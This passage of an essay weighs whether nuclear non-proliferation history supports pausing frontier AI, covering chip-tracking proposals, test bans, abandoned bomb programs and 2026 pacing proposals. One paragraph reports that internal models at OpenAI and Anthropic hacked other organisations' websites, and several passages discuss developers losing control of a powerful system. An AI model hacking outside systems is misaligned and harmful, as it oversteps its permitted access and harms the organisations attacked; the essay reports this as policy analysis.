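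PauseAI proposes that inspectors catch cheating by tracking the specialised chips used to train large AI systems, as they track the materials for nuclear weapons. The supply chain is unusually narrow. ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures the chips, and Nvidia designs the leading ones for AI. A laboratory might hide its research, but it would have trouble obtaining tens of thousands of chips without a supplier noticing.

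By late 2026 the best Chinese models trailed the leading American ones by only months, so PauseAI goes too far when it concludes that a ban in the United States, or even in California alone, could pause the most advanced AI because everyone else is "pretty far behind".

### Borrowing from non-proliferation

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good, hosted a debate on pausing AI. Scott Alexander, whose objections Grace had answered the year before, summarised it in *Pause For Thought* (2023). Nobody defended a simple six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter. Most thought it would change little because companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big training runs anyway.

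The participants agreed more on how a serious pause would have to work. Governments would ban AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power and monitor high-performance chips to catch companies that broke the ban. They would refuse to export these chips to countries that stayed outside, and put diplomatic pressure on those countries, as they do to enforce nuclear non-proliferation. Such tools from nuclear history can be useful whether or not most states that wanted a bomb gave up trying to get one. The idea was still current in 2026, when the writer Sebastian Mallaby called for an AI equivalent of the NPT, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*.

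Alexander notes that Israel has found "creative" ways to slow Iran's nuclear program and that countries could try similar methods against China's chip industry, but he warns that great powers doing this to each other risk a wider conflict. The United States could make Taiwan end its nuclear program because it was Taiwan's protector, but it has no comparable leverage over China.

Gerald Monroe thought the history of nuclear weapons showed that an AI pause was impossible, since many countries did build the bomb. David Manheim drew the opposite lesson from the same history. He thought a pause could work, since some arms treaties succeeded and fewer countries have the bomb than would have without international cooperation.

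They disagreed about what counts as success. Nine nuclear states is a good result for people who expected twenty-five, but an AI pause with nine exceptions would fail if one dangerous system is enough to cause the harm it is meant to prevent. Matthew Barnett, another participant, made this point to Alexander about bans in general, arguing that stopping AI in the United States achieves little if somebody can train it in Switzerland. Manheim later conceded that Monroe's nuclear analogy had persuaded him that a full moratorium would be harder than he had argued, but he still rejected Monroe's view that a moratorium would take a series of extremely improbable events.

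Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made a more forceful argument against a pause from nuclear history. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), she predicted that countries would race for artificial general intelligence as the major powers had raced for the bomb. She rejected the chemical weapons ban as a precedent because chemical weapons offer far less of an advantage than AI would. She also expected a partial pause to push research into less careful countries and to create hostility between countries that joined the pause and those that didn't, perhaps to the point of war.

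A comment on *AI pause will likely backfire* objected that treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons had not turned out that way. The commenter expected a pause to create a taboo, as has happened with human cloning, which few countries want to permit.

Belrose's choice of comparison matters more than her forecasts. Sweden, Taiwan and most of the other states that gave up their nuclear weapons programs were not major powers. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China all built the bomb, and the United States and China now lead in AI. If AI offers as much power as the bomb did, Sweden's example gives little reason to expect those two countries to hold back.

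### A pause that lasts too long

Barnett feared that governments might start a pause and be unable to end it. He divided past moratoriums into those that were soon lifted and those that became lasting bans. His examples of the first kind were the moratorium on recombinant DNA that preceded Asilomar and a 2014 halt to gain-of-function research. His examples of the second were the bans on human cloning and germline editing, and the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which he says the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 made permanent.

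By this sorting, the Institute had asked for six months and cited, among its four examples, two bans that have no end date.

The test moratorium fits Barnett's scheme less well than the bans on cloning. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958, but France, which was not part of the arrangement, exploded its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, and the United States soon followed. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, so the nuclear powers could keep developing new weapons. Someone arguing that a rival will undermine a pause could cite this case as easily as Barnett does.

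Barnett estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power was supposed to last three months but became part of the country's exit from nuclear energy. He argued that an AI pause might also last longer than planned, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe, so nobody could show that it was time to lift the pause.

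He also thought that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. The price of computing has halved every two or three years, so even if a ban made chips about ten times as expensive, hardware progress could cancel the effect within a decade. Better training methods would reduce the cost further, and governments would have to suppress ordinary research to prevent that.

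Jeffrey Heninger, who had researched the AI Impacts case studies, replied that long pauses are usually much duller than this. No American reactor begun after 1978 came into service until 2023, because regulators kept adding requirements until new plants cost too much to build. Someone in 1978 who learned this was coming might have guessed at a war, an economic collapse or a tyranny, since the government had expected in 1973 that nuclear power would supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000. It has supplied about a fifth since the late 1980s, and the rest of the economy kept growing.

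Heninger argues that AI could go the same way because governments can prevent innovation more easily than proliferation. A few cities produce most of the innovation in any industry, and they depend on skilled people, investors and stable laws. If regulation destroys one of these clusters, he argues, it usually doesn't move somewhere else. Once a technology exists, other countries can copy it much more easily, because the designs are available and the benefits are obvious.

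If he is right, the spread of the bomb was harder to stop than AI would be to pause, and partial success at stopping it should encourage people who want a pause. But nobody prevented the bomb's invention, because of fear of Germany. Nuclear power fits Heninger's claim better, but it lacks the rivalry that makes pausing AI difficult. France went on to get most of its electricity from reactors without threatening the United States.

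A commenter on Heninger's essay raised another difference. A company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps recover its costs a few years later, while a reactor takes much longer to pay off, so politicians will find AI harder to give up. A reply said that governments did not yet see AI as an enormous prize, noting that Britain's main strategy document mentioned AI 15 times, "nuclear" 43 times and "cyber" 45 times. An American president has since declared that whoever wins AI wins, so that view of governments, though reasonable in 2023, is now hard to maintain.

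## Garrison Lovely's case from abandoned bomb programs, and the objections to it

In July 2025 the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely used the abandoned bomb programs more directly than Grace or the supporters of the pause letter had. In his Guardian article *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course*, he answered Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman had said in 2019 that technology happens because it is possible, paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the design of the first atomic bomb.

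Lovely argues that the bomb was not inevitable, because the United States built it to beat a German program that was not a serious rival. He also argues that most states that sought the bomb gave up, and that diplomacy was the reason. He cites gene-splicing, cloning, the ozone treaty and the closure of American coal plants as well, so his case against inevitability does not depend on the nuclear examples. He concedes that somebody may eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), but says it matters a great deal whether that takes five years or a hundred.

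### The race with Germany

Lovely calls the bomb of 1945 a "highly contingent and unlikely outcome". He quotes the historian Philip Zelikow, who is unsure when "or possibly even if" anyone would have built one if the United States had not done so during the war. Haydn Belfield had told the story at more length in his 2022 essay *Are you really in a race?*, addressed to people who worry about AI.

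Szilard and the other refugee physicists reasonably believed they were racing Hitler, since German scientists had been the first to split a heavy atom. President Roosevelt approved an atomic program on 9 October 1941. In June 1942 Germany decided against a bomb project. Its physicists and its armaments minister, Albert Speer, expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the materials and workers. Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist, also could not guarantee that a chain reaction wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. The Americans achieved their first chain reaction that December, six months after Germany's decision.

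Belfield thinks the imagined race may have brought the bomb forward by a decade. The project cost 0.4 percent of American GDP in its peak year, which would have been hard to justify in peacetime, and the Soviet Union caught up within four years of the war only because its spies had penetrated the project. Zelikow's doubt about whether the bomb would have been built at all is harder to accept, because a British government committee had concluded by mid-1941 that a bomb was feasible, and the Soviet Union began a small project during the war. But a decade's delay would be enough to support the argument for slowing AI.

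Germany's leaders gave up the bomb because they expected it to arrive too late, so their decision was not technological restraint in any useful sense. But the episode does show that careful people can decide to build a weapon because they believe "someone else will", even when they are wrong about the one rival that matters. They can also keep building after the evidence for that belief is gone. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project after learning in late 1944 that there was no German program to deter.

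Belfield's other main case is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1961. A new estimate that year put the number at four, compared with about forty American missiles, but the United States continued its build-up anyway.

One reader objected that this was hindsight, and that the scientists were right to act when Hitler might have been first. Belfield agreed that their choice was defensible, but said that accurate information in 1942 would have been valuable. Another reader pointed out that American officials had also erred the other way when they expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build a bomb. Belfield replied that he was offering a cautionary tale and made no claim about how often such mistakes happen.

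Lovely advises being highly confident that a rival is sprinting before joining in. He suggests checking whether top researchers have stopped publishing, where the large computing clusters are and what governments are spending. By that test, the AI race of 2026 is at least partly real. Szilard had to guess what Heisenberg was doing, but anyone can download the leading Chinese models and see that Chinese companies are competing. Whether China's government is sprinting towards superintelligence is much less clear, and the German case is still a good warning against assuming that it is.

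Belfield also gives a counterexample to the hope that restraint will spread. In November 1969 President Nixon announced the end of the American biological weapons program. The Soviet Union assumed that the Americans would cheat on the 1972 convention banning such weapons, and its leader, Leonid Brezhnev, expanded the secret Soviet program, which became the largest in history. In the comments under his essay, Belfield adds that the Soviet program had military and industrial backers who gained from its growth.

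The United States ended its biological weapons program, while the Soviet Union expanded its own. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors who could have shown Soviet leaders that the American program had ended. The United States could withstand the mistake because it still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, but an AI company that stops has no comparable protection.

### Three dozen programs and one treaty

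Lovely writes that states abandoned most of "roughly three-dozen" nuclear programs. That total is accurate only if it includes states that merely considered building a bomb. He attributes the abandonments to a norm against proliferation that governments created through "deliberate statecraft", such as the NPT.

The statecraft part of this explanation fits both Taiwan's case and Levite's wider conclusion about American policy. The treaty is a weaker explanation. It came too late for several programs, and it did not reliably stop members that wanted the bomb. Taiwan, Iraq and Libya all worked on nuclear weapons after ratifying it. States that had already decided against the bomb also gave up little by signing, so the treaty achieved less than its long list of members without nuclear weapons suggests. It may have helped mainly by making pressure easier to apply, since it gave inspectors a right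 of entry and other governments grounds to punish members that broke it.

Lovely also cites nuclear arms reduction, which deserves more attention than he gives it. The world now has less than 20 percent of the warheads it had at the 1986 peak, largely because of international agreements, and Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing to scrap them all. Lovely credits the Nuclear Freeze movement, a campaign with millions of supporters, with changing Reagan's mind about disarmament. This is a closer parallel than Sweden because the United States and the Soviet Union were the two leading rivals, as the United States and China are in AI. But they were reducing stockpiles of a weapon they both kept, and a similar reduction in AI would offer little protection if, as Korzekwa warned, a single system might be enough to endanger everyone.

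### The first builder

Non-proliferation limited the spread of nuclear weapons but did not stop the first countries from building them. Five countries had tested bombs before the NPT opened for signature, and the treaty let them keep their weapons. The states that did most to enforce it already had the bomb, whereas a government that wanted to prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI system would have to refrain from building one itself.

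How much this damages Lovely's argument depends on the danger. Non-proliferation is a good model if the worry is that terrorists or small states will misuse powerful AI, because the world can then tolerate a few careful builders. But if developers might lose control of the first sufficiently powerful system, stopping later ones doesn't help. Lovely is mainly worried about loss of control, since he compares AGI to a new species that might see humanity as an anthill in the way of a dam.

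Restraint from every developer is hard to get, even if each one is more likely to show it than the two in three used earlier. If each developer independently had a hypothetical 75 percent chance of giving up a dangerous system, all of them would do so about 24 percent of the time with five developers and about 6 percent of the time with ten. For an even chance that all ten give it up, each would need a 93 percent chance of doing so.

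But countries' nuclear decisions influenced one another, so they shouldn't be treated as independent. The United States and Taiwan started programs because they feared a rival, but restraint spread as well. Argentina and Brazil, which had been rivals, wound down their programs and agreed to inspect each other.

Suppose there is a 60 percent chance of a working agreement. Each developer has a 95 percent chance of giving up if there is an agreement and a 45 percent chance if there isn't. Each developer's overall chance of giving up is still 75 percent, but the chance that they all do is much higher.

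| Developers | All give up, if they decide independently | All give up, if an agreement may influence them all |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 24% | 47% |
| Ten | 6% | 36% |

Influence can also work against restraint. If exactly one of four developers always goes ahead when the other three stop, and each is equally likely to be that one, then each still stops 75 percent of the time, but the chance that all four stop is zero. This is an extreme case of the "someone else will" argument. The important question about AI is therefore whether one developer's restraint makes the others more likely to hold back or more tempted to go ahead.

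### Why AI may be harder to restrain than the bomb

In the AI company Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe how AI systems are taking over the work of building their successors. They would like the world to have the option of a pause, but warn that the temptation to keep going during one would be enormous, because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". They also say that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and depend on general-purpose equipment.

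They also object that there isn't enough time. They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped a whole class of missiles, as proof that rivals can verify an agreement about complex technology. But they say that such regimes took decades to build, and "We don't have that long." The formal negotiations for that treaty took about six years, which is shorter than decades but still very slow by the standards of AI. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. That condition is convenient for a company near the front because nobody can yet meet it, though verification is in fact difficult.

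In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein (2026) thinks the company understated the barriers to a global pause. He notes that Favaro and Clark never mention China in their analysis, although a pause would be impossible without it. He expects China to discuss safeguards largely to reduce the American advantage.

The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) offers a more hopeful reading, based on self-interest. The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an uncontrollable AI system could threaten that no matter which country built it. President Xi has said in a speech that AI must remain under human control, though this is weak evidence that China would accept limits. The argument applies Grace's point about shared reasons to the government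 that most worries her critics.

The most hostile critics reject the comparison with weapons altogether. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, call AI arms control a "category error". They argue that inspectors can count missiles but would have nothing to count with AI, because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack. They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote this part of their paper. They also cite Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology, because some of the technology and trained people ended up in weapons programs. They add that Germany broke the Treaty of Versailles and that the Soviet Union cheated on arms treaties.

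Their account of history is one-sided because it covers treaties that failed but not the states that gave up bomb programs. The research described earlier also found that civilian reactors rarely led to a bomb. They put the chance that a treaty would limit advanced AI work in autocracies at "essentially zero", yet Taiwan was an autocracy when it gave up its program, though it did so under pressure that nobody can put on China.

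The commercial value of AI is a bigger problem for Lovely's analogy. Giving up the bomb usually saved a government money, and no company was selling warheads to the public. More than a billion people use AI, and the methods that might produce a dangerous system also help people write software and search for new drugs. Companies and their customers would therefore lose out for as long as a pause lasted. AI also has no obvious point at which more power stops being useful, whereas a country that can already destroy its enemy's cities gains little from a bigger bomb.

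The danger of superintelligence is also harder to demonstrate. Everyone could understand what had happened to Hiroshima before the nuclear treaties were made, but a pause on superintelligence would have to come before what it is meant to prevent. Smaller accidents may provide some of the missing evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' websites. According to the Center for American Progress, both companies paused training on their new models, but largely resumed it after strengthening their safeguards.

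### Chips in place of uranium

Lovely responds to the worry about enforcement by pointing, as PauseAI does, to the narrow supply chain for chips. He suggests that governments could order cloud computing providers to halt training runs that break the rules, and could apply the rules only to developers able to spend more than $100 million on a single run.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, works out a version of this in detail in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium, since both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. He thinks chips are easier to control, because manufacturers can build the controls into them. A chip's response time to a signal could show roughly where it is, and chips could be designed to connect only to others on an approved list, or to stop working unless a regulator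 keeps renewing their permission. Aguirre would start with a limit of 10<sup>27</sup> calculations for any one system, which was more than anyone had used when he wrote.

These proposals are a good reply to the claim that there is nothing to inspect. Dodge and Hochberg rely on the same bottleneck, since they want the United States to deny advanced chips to China. They admit that some chips get past current export controls, and cite three men charged in Singapore over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Smuggling that governments can't stop would weaken both plans, but controls that did stop it could also help to verify an agreement.

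Aguirre acknowledges that chip controls have limits, conceding in a footnote that the record "isn't great" for stopping major powers from building technology they strongly want. He therefore thinks the United States and China must each decide for themselves not to build superintelligence, and that a treaty would then reassure each about the other. Sweden's decision is a better precedent for such a choice than Taiwan's.

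Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks such a decision could be rational even between rivals. He imagines a 50 percent chance of extinction if one country rushes to build superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. As in Grace's safety-or-suicide race, each country does best to copy the other, since rushing alone would raise the chance of extinction from 10 to 50 percent. In this example, one side's restraint encourages the other's, the opposite of what Favaro and Clark fear. Carlsmith admits that this reasoning fails if either government doesn't believe in the danger.

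He is also more cautious than Lovely or Aguirre about how long chip controls would work. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress might slow during a pause, or AI researchers might speed it up. This is a serious weakness in the comparison with nuclear weapons, because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb has not fallen at a similar rate.

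Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but he doubts that a pause could last for decades. Like Barnett, he fears the surveillance needed to stop research on better methods. Ending a pause safely would also be difficult. International inspectors would have to study a country's most valuable AI secrets to judge whether its next system was safe, whereas nuclear inspectors can account for uranium without seeing a bomb design.

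By late 2026 the policy debate was more about preparing ways to slow AI development than about stopping it. The Center for American Progress reports that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It also reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed legally requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He made the proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and said that Anthropic would begin with a 14-day wait of its own.
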